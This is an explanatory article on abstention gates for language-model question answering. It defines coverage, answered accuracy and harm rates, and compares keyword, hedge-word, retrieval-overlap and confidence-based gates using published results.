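# Abstention gates for language model question answering: coverage, accuracy and harm

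## What is an abstention gate, and how are coverage, accuracy and harm defined?

An abstention gate is a rule that determines, for each question put to a language model, whether the user sees the model's answer or a message saying that the system will not answer. Language models write fluent text whether or not it is true, so readers often cannot tell a false answer from a true one by looking at it. The gate is meant to withhold the wrong answers, but it also withholds some that are right.

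### Score, threshold and decision

In a system with an abstention gate, an answering model takes a question and produces a candidate answer. The gate computes a score and compares it with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the system shows the answer, and otherwise it abstains. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) write the output as a pair (ŷ, c), where ŷ is the predicted answer and c is the confidence. The system shows ŷ when c ≥ γ, where γ is the threshold. Raising γ reduces the number of answers shown, and if the score is good, the answers removed are mostly wrong.

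The score need not be a probability. If the share of questions answered is fixed, two scores that rank the answers identically will withhold the same ones. Kamath and colleagues therefore distinguish abstention from calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of correct answers. A model that gives 99% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time, and 90% to answers that are right 50% of the time, is poorly calibrated but may still rank its answers well. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, which is 0.5 if the scores are random.

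*Getting MoRE out of Mixture of Language Model Reasoning Experts* (2023) gives an example of such a system answering a question. Four copies of Codex, an OpenAI model, each answer under a different prompt: one for factual recall, one for multi-step questions, one for mathematics and one for common sense. A random forest, which is a classifier that combines many decision trees, then scores the four candidate answers. It was trained on 1,200 questions with known answers to predict whether a candidate is correct, and its inputs include each copy's confidence, the length of each answer and how much the copies agree. In the example, two copies gave the same answer, which raised that answer's score. The system's final candidate was 13, while the correct answer was 14. The candidate's score was still below the threshold, so the system abstained.

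This gate needs a finished answer to score, but other gates use only the question. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a query, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. Delegation differs from abstention because the person still gets an answer, but a gate could use the same decision. The decision also takes little compute. In one mathematics test, a model with 4 billion parameters used about 151 tokens (word fragments) per decision, without writing a solution first.

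It is less clear whether a score based on the question alone is much less accurate. In the Codex system, a classifier that picked among the four copies from the question alone reached 50.2% accuracy averaged over 12 datasets, against 57.6% for one that also compared their answers. That test measured how well the classifiers chose an answer and did not involve abstention. Yang and colleagues trained the answering model itself to make the decision. Without using any answer, it scored 0.80 on macro-F1, a measure that weighs both kinds of decision equally, against 0.78 for the best method that sampled five answers.

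### From reading machines to question answering

The idea is much older than language models. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) designed a machine to read printed characters corrupted by wear or electrical noise. It had one output channel for each character and another for rejection, and one of Chow's aims was to minimize the error rate for a given rejection rate. A later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave a general relation between the two rates. As stated in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely label falls below a cut-off, which depends on the penalty for rejecting.

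Chow assumed that the designer knows the relevant probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped that assumption and studied what a classifier can achieve with only a sample of examples. They describe a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f predicts a label and g determines whether to accept the prediction. They also studied how much such a classifier must reject to avoid all errors. If the designer starts from a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is perfect, the classifier can avoid errors by rejecting every input on which the rules that fit the training data disagree. The share rejected then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of training examples. For infinite families of rules, including ordinary linear classifiers, the classifier must reject everything under some distributions of inputs.

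In question answering, IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show Jeopardy!, already had a separate stage that judged whether a proposed answer was correct. Kamath and colleagues added a test that included questions unlike those in training, as users' questions often are. They trained BERT, a small language model by present standards, to find answers in passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and then tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD and an unfamiliar dataset. When the score was the model's own highest probability, the system could answer 48.2% of the questions at 80% accuracy. A second, separately trained model that predicted the first one's errors raised this to 56.1%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 74.9%.

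Chow's machine selected from a fixed alphabet, and BERT selected a span of a given passage. Current language models write free text, in which many wordings can express the same correct answer. This makes the probability of any one wording a poor estimate of the probability that the answer is right, so designers have to construct a score another way.

### Uncertain, unanswerable and forbidden

People use "abstention" to mean different things. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses it for any refusal to answer and groups the reasons by whether they lie in the query, the model's knowledge or human values. Suppose a service answers questions about medicines. One person asks whether two drugs interact. The answer is in the reference books, but the model is likely to get it wrong, so the service abstains because of uncertainty. Another person asks what dose their doctor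 had in mind, which nobody could tell from the question. A third asks how to drug someone without their noticing. The model may well have a correct answer, but the service refuses because its rules forbid the request.

Kamath and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from unanswerability. In a benchmark of unanswerable questions, the system should abstain when no reader could infer the answer from the passage, whereas in selective prediction it should abstain when its own answer would be wrong. A better model has less reason to abstain because of uncertainty, but just as much reason to decline unanswerable questions. It may have more reason to refuse forbidden ones, because its help would be more useful to the person asking.

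A model can be uncertain for more than one reason. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the data leave open which label is right, from novelty rejection, where the training data contain little or nothing like the input. Kamath and colleagues point out that models answer a fair share of novel questions correctly, so a gate that rejected all of them would be too conservative.

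One system can apply all the grounds for abstention together. In the preprint of the survey, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) give each its own score and threshold: a(x) for whether question x has an answer, c(x, y) for confidence in answer y, and h for whether the question and answer fit human values. The system abstains if any score is below its threshold. The published version makes the decision graded to allow for partial abstention, such as when a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. It also counts a cautious answer with a disclaimer as a form of abstention. A strict gate has only two outcomes, answering and abstaining, so an answer with a disclaimer counts as an answer. This convention affects comparisons across papers, because the same replies give a lower coverage if hedged ones count as abstentions.

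### Wrong answers and harmful answers

The survey's separate functions for confidence and human values reflect the difference between incorrect answers and harmful ones. Giving the wrong year for the opening of a bridge almost never causes harm, but giving the wrong maximum dose of a painkiller can put someone in hospital. A correct answer can also do harm, for example by giving a stalker someone's home address. A gate whose score tracks correctness will therefore reduce harm only to the extent that harmful answers get low scores.

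Harm is also harder to label than error. An evaluator can usually check an answer against a reference, but whether it harms anyone depends on who asked and what they did next, which a test set rarely records. Evaluators therefore need a rule, such as counting an answer as harmful if a person who acted on it would probably come to harm. Two teams with different rules can report different harm rates for identical answers. Yes-or-no labels also don't record severity, so a mild rash counts as much as a death.

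### The four rates

Suppose people ask N questions and the system answers A of them. Of those A answers, C are correct and H are harmful. Then:

- coverage = A / N
- answered accuracy = C / A
- answered harm = H / A
- total harm = H / N

One minus answered accuracy is the answered error rate, which the literature calls selective risk. Since H / N = (A / N) × (H / A), the two harm rates obey an identity:

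total harm = coverage × answered harm

The identity also follows from the definitions of El-Yaniv and Wiener, although they do not discuss harm. They define coverage as the average of g, the share of inputs that the classifier accepts, and risk as the average loss on accepted inputs:

R(f, g) = E[ℓ · g] / E[g]

Here ℓ is a loss between 0 and 1. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is the answered error rate. If ℓ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, R is answered harm, and multiplying R by coverage gives total harm, E[ℓ · g]. El-Yaniv and Wiener's loss depends only on the predicted and true labels, whereas harm also depends on the question and the person, but the algebra is the same. They note that a classifier can trivially reach zero risk by rejecting every input, so neither answered rate is very informative without coverage. Each setting of a gate's threshold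 gives one operating point, a pair of coverage and error rate, and a risk-coverage curve joins these points.

"Answered harm" is not a standard term, and papers calculate harm rates using different denominators. The preprint by Wen and colleagues defines coverage as above and calls answered accuracy "reliable accuracy". It also lists a rate of unsafe responses, calculated only over cases where the system should have abstained. A 5% harm rate therefore means something very different depending on whether it is a share of all questions, answered questions or dangerous questions.

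Withheld correct answers are correct answers that the system would have given had it not abstained. Rejection precision is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. To compute either quantity, an evaluator must run the model on the declined questions and mark its answers. The preprint's "abstention precision" differs from rejection precision because it is based on human labels of which questions call for abstention. Withholding a wrong answer to a question that people labelled as answerable counts as a mistake under abstention precision but as a success under rejection precision.

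### A thousand questions and Gate A

An invented example makes the definitions concrete. A service receives 1,000 questions, 200 about medication and 800 about general matters. Without a gate, the answering model would produce these results:

| Questions | Correct | Wrong but harmless | Harmful | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 150 | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| General | 550 | 230 | 20 | 800 |
| Total | 700 | 240 | 60 | 1,000 |

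For simplicity, every harmful answer here is also wrong, so the three outcome columns add up to the total. The model gets 75% of the medication questions right and 68.75% of the general ones, but its medication errors are far more often harmful. Of its 50 errors on medication questions, 40 are harmful, compared with 20 of its 250 errors on general questions.

Gate A declines every question that contains a medication word. In the language of scores, a question gets 0 if it contains a word from the list and 1 if it does not, and the threshold is 1. The example also supposes that the list works perfectly, so that it catches all 200 medication questions and none of the others. The service then answers only the 800 general questions:

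| Rate | Answer everything | Gate A |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1,000 / 1,000 = 100% | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Answered accuracy | 700 / 1,000 = 70% | 550 / 800 = 68.75% |
| Answered harm | 60 / 1,000 = 6% | 20 / 800 = 2.5% |
| Total harm | 60 / 1,000 = 6% | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |

The identity holds for Gate A, since 80% of 2.5% is 2%. Of the 200 answers it withholds, 150 would have been correct and 50 wrong, so its rejection precision is 25%.

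## How do gates based on words decide, and how well do they work?

A gate based on words looks for particular words, or counts the words that two texts share, without estimating whether the answer is right. The words can come from the question, the model's answer, or a passage the system has retrieved from a collection of documents. A real word list would rarely work as perfectly as Gate A's.

### Keywords in the question

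The simplest design is a list of words and patterns. Before the model writes anything, the software puts the question into lower case, splits it into words and checks each one against the list. A single match makes the system abstain. Patterns cover things that a list can't enumerate, such as any number followed by "mg". Suppose a health service uses that pattern along with the words "dose", "overdose", "ibuprofen" and "warfarin" (a drug that prevents blood clots):

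| Question | Match | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| What is the highest daily dose of ibuprofen? | dose, ibuprofen | Abstain |
| How many Advil can I have in a day? | none | Answer |
| What dose "ibid." mean in a footnote? | dose | Abstain |
| I don't need the dose, just the year aspirin went on sale. | dose | Abstain |

Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, so the second question means the same as the first, but the system answers it. The third person mistyped "does". The fourth said they didn't want a dose, but the rule ignores negation. The designer could add "Advil" to the list, but then the system would also refuse to say which company makes it. A longer list blocks more dangerous questions, but also more harmless ones.

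This kind of rule has only one operating point between answering everything and answering nothing. To change the coverage, the designer has to edit the list or require more than one match.

Even a perfect word list would identify only a question's topic, so its effect on accuracy depends on how the model's errors are spread across topics. In the Gate A example, the model did slightly better on medication than on everything else, so withholding those questions lowered answered accuracy. Withholding a topic can also raise accuracy. In *MRI-Eval*, Radau (2026) tested language models on 1,365 questions about magnetic resonance imaging. Without multiple-choice options, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 60.3% right overall but only 29.8% of the 406 questions about operating scanners made by GE. A gate that declined exactly those 406 would have left 959 answers with an accuracy of about 73%, and about 70% of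 the answers it withheld would have been wrong. This is a best case, because it relies on Radau's own category labels instead of a word list and picks the topic after seeing the results.

### Hedging words in the answer

Another design lets the model answer, then withholds the answer if it contains a phrase such as "I think", "might", "possibly" or "not sure". If someone asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, this gate withholds the correct answer "I think it was 1932" but lets through the wrong answer "It opened in 1930". The gate would also withhold "Ibuprofen may cause stomach bleeding", where "may" means that the drug does this to some people, not that the claim is in doubt. A carelessly written list would also catch the month of May or the phrase "there is no doubt".

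This design can only work if models hedge more when they are wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They asked each question once in full and once with a crucial detail removed. Two of the researchers marked the answers and judged from the wording whether each was hedged. Because people judged the hedging, the results show roughly how much information the hedges carried, before any further loss from using a crude word list.

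The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% to 82.5% by model. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones, so a gate could use hedges to reduce errors, but only modestly. The published percentages imply 1,169 attempted answers, about 200 of them hedged. A gate that withheld those 200 would have shown 83% of the attempted answers and lowered the error rate among the answers shown from 44.3% to 40.2%. It would have stopped about 128 wrong answers and 72 correct ones. Withholding 200 answers at random would have stopped about 89 wrong ones.

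Sadi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.56 for hedging as a sign of error. For a score with only two values, the AUROC follows directly from two rates:

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of wrong answers with a hedge − share of correct answers with a hedge)

Here the shares were 24.7% and 11.1%, which gives 0.57. This differs slightly from the published figure because Sadi and colleagues used three levels of certainty. If the models had never hedged a correct answer, the formula would still give only 0.62. The main limitation is that most wrong answers contain no hedge for a gate to detect.

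One question asked for Geronimo's tribe, and the shortened version, which left out his name, was "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification, or declined, on 33.7% of the shortened questions and guessed at the rest. Their error rate on attempted answers rose from 39.1% on the full questions to 52.0% on the shortened ones. Wrong answers carried a hedge only slightly more often, 27.3% of the time on shortened questions and 22.3% on full ones, and that difference could easily be chance. A model had to assume a particular chief to name a tribe, but only 27 of the 471 attempted answers mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it. The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

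Among attempted answers in the same data, the models got 57.4% of specialist questions and 34.0% of general ones wrong. As a rough comparison, a score that recorded only whether a question was specialist would have had an AUROC of about 0.62 at these rates, somewhat better than the hedges. This probably overstates how well topic rules work, because about half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so the specialist label partly identified tricky questions.

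In the MRI test, Radau found that hedging predicted errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 across 5,460 free-text answers from four models. The models made enough errors to test this, since accuracy ranged from 76% to 96% on one topic and from 14% to 30% on another. Radau does not explain how he detected the hedges, so a poor detector could account for part of the result.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a hedge. The two raters in the study by Sadi and colleagues agreed only moderately at first, with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. They reached full agreement after rereading their definitions, under which "might" is a hedge and "likely" is not. A word list avoids this disagreement by treating each word the same way every time, but somebody still has to decide which words count as hedges.

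### Telling the model to hedge

A designer can also instruct the model to hedge. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) does this in a system that answers from retrieved facts and the model's own knowledge. The model first writes short notes from that knowledge. A small, separately trained network then gives each note a confidence score, which the software turns into a phrase: "I am confident" from 0.8 upwards, "I believe" from 0.5, and "I am not sure, but possibly" below that. Finally, the model is told to write an answer whose hedges match those in the notes.

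Pham and Tran checked the part of each answer that the model presented as its own knowledge. They used two models, a Qwen model from Alibaba and a smaller Llama model from Meta:

| Wording | Qwen: claims | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: claims | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or similar | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe" or similar | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure" or similar | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
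| No hedge word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Here the wording did track accuracy. A gate that showed only the confident claims would have had 80% accuracy and 24% coverage with Qwen, and 71% accuracy and 42% coverage with Llama. A gate that withheld only the two weaker wordings would have raised accuracy from 62% to 64% with Qwen and from 60% to 67% with Llama. The obstacle is that Qwen left out the hedge in 67% of its answers despite the instruction (last row of the table). These answers contained 726 of its 993 wrong claims.

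A gate that ranked the claims by wording, with unhedged claims below confidently worded ones and above the rest, would have an AUROC of about 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama. The network's numbers, before the software turned them into phrases, ranked true notes above false ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. The results aren't strictly comparable because the notes and the final claims are different items. Still, designers who have access to the numbers have little reason to use the phrases for gating.

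Giving each phrase in a hedge list its own score, such as 0.7 for "I think" and 0.4 for "perhaps", might improve the list. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether such scores would be stable, using 13 models and 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling further answers and counting how many contradicted it. This measures how consistent the model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing each phrase.

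When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average confidence to estimate the model's confidence on new questions from the same dataset, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different dataset, it was 0.12 to 0.29. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of this similarity came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between rankings fell for four of the five models they highlight, and for one Qwen model it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A gate that scores each phrase separately would therefore probably need new scores for each task, and may work little better than a simple check for any hedge.

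### Overlap with a retrieved passage

Many systems search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find. A gate can then count the words that the question shares with the best passage. Let T(q) be the set of words in the question after removing common ones such as "the", "can" and "with", and T(p) the same for the passage. The score is the size of their intersection:

L(q, p) = |T(q) ∩ T(p)|

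Shoaib, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIC*, use this score with a threshold of two shared words. The usual refinement is BM25, a formula from search engines that gives rare words more weight:

BM25(q, p) = Σ IDF(t) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × length of p / average length))

The sum runs over the words t in the question. Here f is the number of times t occurs in the passage, and k and b are constants that the designer sets. IDF(t) is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain t. If a word occurs once in a passage of average length, the fraction equals 1, so the word adds its IDF to the sum.

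Suppose someone asks "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?", which leaves the words "take", "ibuprofen" and "warfarin". The collection has 10,000 passages. "Take" occurs in 4,000 of them and each drug name in 20, so "take" adds 0.9 to the score and each drug name adds 6.2. Treating three passages as average in length, the scores are:

| Passage | Shared words | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin, because together they can cause serious bleeding. | 3 | 13.3 |
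| Take ibuprofen with food. | 2 | 7.1 |
| Take unused ibuprofen and warfarin to a pharmacy for disposal. | 3 | 13.3 |

With a threshold of two shared words, all three passages allow the system to answer. A BM25 threshold of 10 rules out the advice about food. Neither score separates the warning from the advice on disposal, which doesn't address the question. If the person had asked "Is Advil safe with blood thinners?", the warning would have scored zero, although it contains the answer.

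The same calculation can check whether the passage supports the model's answer. But the lists of common words to be ignored usually include "not", so the answer "You can take ibuprofen with warfarin" shares all three of its remaining words with the warning it contradicts. High overlap also gives no protection when the passage itself is false. Pham and Tran replaced correct facts in the retrieved material with false ones, and Qwen then answered 69.2% of the questions wrongly. In one case the material stated that John Steinbeck's award was the Alabama Hall of Fame, and the model repeated it, giving a wrong answer that matched its source perfectly.

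Paraphrase can defeat these gates in two ways. The system may find no match and abstain although a good passage exists, or it may match the wrong passage and answer. O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, gives evidence of the second failure. His system compares the words of a question with the titles of 8,146 concepts and adds the matching entries to the model's prompt. With the original questions, the entries contained on average 96.4% of the names that a correct answer should mention. When the questions avoided the collection's vocabulary, this fell to 32.8%. O'Hare had also built a backup search, switched off during the tests, to run when the word match found nothing. It would have run on only 2 of 506 questions, because almost every rephrased question still matched something, usually the wrong thing. His gate controls whether to add text to the prompt, but a gate that abstained only when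 nothing matched would also have let almost all of these questions through. A higher threshold might have caught more of them.

In the LOGIC benchmark, a system receives an engineer's request and a list of recent changes to an aircraft's electrical design, and must select the changes the request refers to or abstain. Shoaib and colleagues compared the overlap rule with a stricter exact rule, which selects a change only if the request contains a complete phrase found in that change's record and in no other. They scored both with F1, which penalises missed and mistaken selections and equals 1 when there are none. On 96 requests that used distinctive wording from the records, the exact rule scored 1.00 and the overlap rule 0.97. On 12 paraphrased requests, the exact rule scored 0.00 and the overlap rule 0.18, while three small language models scored between 0.50 and 0.64. The drop is too large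 to be noise, even with only 12 requests, but choosing a design change is not the same as answering a question.

### The case for word rules

These results favour word rules in settings where people use exact part numbers or drug names, and so does speed. O'Hare's word match takes about 2 milliseconds, while a complete answer from his system typically takes between 90 and 170 seconds. A rule that checks the question can therefore save nearly all the time needed for the answers it blocks, which a rule that checks the answer can't do because the model has already written it.

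Word rules are also easy to inspect. A pharmacist with no training in machine learning can read the list in the example above and notice that "Advil" is missing. The rule always gives the same decision on the same text, and a keyword rule on questions does so even after the operator replaces the model. When the system wrongly blocks or answers a question, staff can find and correct the faulty or missing entry. The correction may cause new false alarms, which they can check for by running the revised list on past questions.

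A gate based on words doesn't check whether the model's answer would be correct, but that may not matter for a known dangerous topic. An operator may want no answers about lethal doses, however accurate the model is, so the gate should detect the topic. People will still get through if they phrase the question innocently, misspell the drug or deliberately avoid the listed words. If one missed question could do serious harm, the list should be only one of several protections.

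A word rule can also check a language model's decision. Shoaib and colleagues tried this in an exploratory analysis added after the main experiment. If the model selected some changes but none of them shared a distinctive phrase with the request, the system abstained. Among requests where abstaining was right, correct abstentions rose to 67% with each of the three models, and unsafe reports fell to 17%. But the share of answerable requests that received a report fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. The check did little for requests that conflicted with themselves or with the records. With every model, four of these six requests still led to an unsafe report. A conflicting request can contain all the right words, in which case a rule that looks for matching words won't stop it.

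## How do gates based on a model's confidence decide, and how well do they work?

A confidence-based gate estimates whether the model's answer is right, which a word list can do only indirectly. The estimate can come from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, its own rating of the answer, the variation among its answers when the question is repeated, or its internal state.

### Scores from a single answer

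A language model writes one token at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The simplest confidence score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. It needs no further computation, but the gate must have access to those probabilities, which some providers don't offer. The score can also be low when the model is confident, because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. If asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, a model might give "1932" a probability of 0.4, "In 1932" 0.3 and "It opened in 1932" 0.2. No wording gets more than 0.4, although the model gives at least 0.9 to the year.

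P(True), a method from 2022, gets around this with a second query. The software shows the model the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. In *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), which compares confidence scores for models that read images, the model must reply "A" for no or "B" for yes. If a and b are the raw scores that the model gives the two letters, then:

P(True) = e^b / (e^a + e^b)

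With a = 1 and b = 3, P(True) is 0.88. The check takes little compute because the model writes only one token. Where the provider hides token probabilities, the software can ask the same question many times and count how often the model replies "True". This is one of two versions of the check in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026).

The software can also ask the model to state its confidence. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) asks for a number from 0 to 100, which the software divides by 100. A model can also state its confidence in words, but the software then has to convert the words to numbers, which has the same problems as hedge lists. Stated confidence requires only the model's text, so it works with any chat model. Its main defect is that it varies too little. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*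 (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

### Scores from repeated answers

Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. An agreement score is the share of sampled answers that match the candidate answer. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gives 20 samples as typical. The Codex system in *Getting MoRE out of Mixture of Language Model Reasoning Experts* compared answers from four prompts instead.

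Semantic entropy, from the same period, measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. A second, smaller model compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose the model answers the question about the bridge ten times:

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share | −p ln p |
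|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | "1932" (3 times), "In 1932" (twice), "It opened in 1932" | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1930 | "1930" (twice), "In 1930" | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1923 | "1923" | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 answers | 1.0 | 0.90 |

If the software had counted each wording as a separate answer, the entropy would have been 1.70, with nearly half of that due to differences in phrasing. The entropy is 0 when all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. Higher entropy means more doubt, so the gate uses the negative of the entropy as its confidence score. With a threshold of −0.5, a score of −0.90 is too low, so the system abstains.

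Entropy uses more information than agreement. Suppose six of ten sampled answers are 1932, so agreement is 60%. The entropy is 0.67 if the other four answers are all 1930, and 1.23 if each is a different year.

### Scores from hidden states

At each token, a model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, from which it derives its next word. A probe is a small classifier that reads one of these lists and predicts whether the answer is right. The usual choice is logistic regression:

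P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, and w and b are weights that the designer fits on questions with marked answers. The answering model doesn't change. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) takes h from the last token of the finished answer. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) takes h from the last token before the answer begins, so the gate can abstain before the model writes anything.

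The six scores place different demands on the operator:

| Score | Access to the model | Extra computation per question | Marked answers to train the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | No |
| P(True) | Token probabilities, or text if sampled | One short query, or several | No |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens or one short query | No |
| Agreement | Text | Often 5 to 20 more answers | No |
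| Semantic entropy | Text | About 10 more answers, compared in pairs | No |
| Probe | Hidden states | Almost none | Yes |

A probe can also approximate semantic entropy with less computation. Phillips and colleagues trained one to predict whether a question's entropy would be above the median. It needs many samples during training but none afterwards.

### Calibration and ranking

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a gate separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives each answer a confidence of 70% and gets 70 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated. But a gate with a threshold of 70% or less shows all 100 answers, and a gate with a higher threshold shows none. The AUROC is 0.5, which means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

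Now suppose another model also gets 70 of 100 answers right. It gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are correct, and 50% confidence to the other 50, of which 25 are correct. This model is perfectly calibrated too. With a threshold of 90%, the system shows 50 answers with an accuracy of 90%. The AUROC is 0.74.

Expected calibration error, the common measure of calibration, can't distinguish these two models. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can bring this error to zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. A low calibration error is therefore not evidence that a gate will work.

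Even a score that ranks answers fairly well can lead a gate to withhold many correct ones. The second model's gate withheld 25 of its 70 correct answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate among the answers shown to 5%, the gate had to withhold 52% of the correct answers. For 1,000 questions, that means showing about 360 correct answers and 19 wrong ones, a coverage of 38%. With an AUROC of 0.85, the gate still withheld about 28% of the correct answers, and this share fell below 5% only once the AUROC reached 0.95. The exact shares depend on the simulated distribution of scores, because two scores with the same AUROC can differ in how many of their most confident answers are wrong.

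### How well the scores rank answers

In a review of published results on factual questions, Yona and colleagues found that most AUROCs fell between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. These models are old or small by current standards, and the strongest systems of 2026 might rank their answers better. By these figures, a confidence gate still separates right answers from wrong ones much better than hedging words did in the tests by Sadi and colleagues and by Radau, which found AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57.

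Stated confidence usually does worse than the other scores. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.60 across four models, while a recalibrated score based on token probabilities reached 0.63 to 0.75. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared confidence expressed in language with token probabilities and with a measure of disagreement in meaning. Averaged over five models, both alternatives ranked answers better on every dataset. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that probes trained on hidden states reached 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. The model therefore contains some of the information a gate needs that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

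### Stated confidence on brain scans

A low AUROC doesn't explain why a score fails. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause. They asked eight open-weight models that read images whether each of 3,888 brain scan slices contained a tumour or gross abnormality. The models answered yes or no and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Of the slices, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a kind of brain tumour, and 2,682 came from healthy volunteers. About 70% of the slices from glioma patients had a marked abnormality.

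The researchers tried every threshold on the patients' slices. No threshold got any of the eight models' error rates down to 5% or less on the slices it answered. With a limit of 10%, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could answer more than 2.5%. The researchers picked these thresholds after seeing the results, so a gate set in advance would probably do worse. Recalibrating the confidence scores wouldn't help, because it leaves their order unchanged.

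Confidence turned out to depend mainly on which answer the model gave. Gemma-4-12B stated an average confidence of 0.969 when it correctly reported an abnormality and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. For "no" answers, the average was 0.905 whether they were right or wrong. The researchers split the covariance between confidence c and correctness z accordingly:

Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(PPV − NPV) + within-answer terms

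Here q is the share of "yes" answers, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average confidence in "yes" and "no" answers, and PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. The within-answer terms measure whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones among cases where the model gave the same reply. Only these terms reflect any ability of the model to detect its own errors beyond its choice of answer.

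For Gemma-4-12B, μ₁ − μ₀ is about 0.06. Among the patients, 83% of its "yes" answers and about 44% of its "no" answers were right, so the first term is positive. Among the volunteers, every "yes" was wrong and every "no" was right, so PPV − NPV is −1 and the first term is negative. The correlation between confidence and correctness among the volunteers was −0.82. For all eight models, this correlation had opposite signs in the two groups. Scanners and image preparation also differed between the groups, but reweighting the patients' slices isolated the effect of the mix of cases. If only 10% of those slices had an abnormality, 81% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers would be wrong, compared with 17% in the original mix.

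This suggests a simple competitor to the gate: ignore confidence and accept all "yes" answers, all "no" answers, or everything, whichever gives the highest coverage within the error limit. At a limit of 20%, the results on the patients' slices were:

| Model | Coverage of confidence gate | Coverage of rule ignoring confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 35.2% |
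| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 2.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.8% | 0% |
| Three other models | 0% | 0% |

MedGemma-4B appears to be more confident when it answers "no", but its "no" answers were right only 38% of the time, so a threshold accepts its worse answers first. The gate's largest gain, with Qwen3.6-27B, is less impressive because that model's "yes" answers were already right 79.8% of the time, a fraction of a point below the limit, and the gate had to remove only a few of them to meet it.

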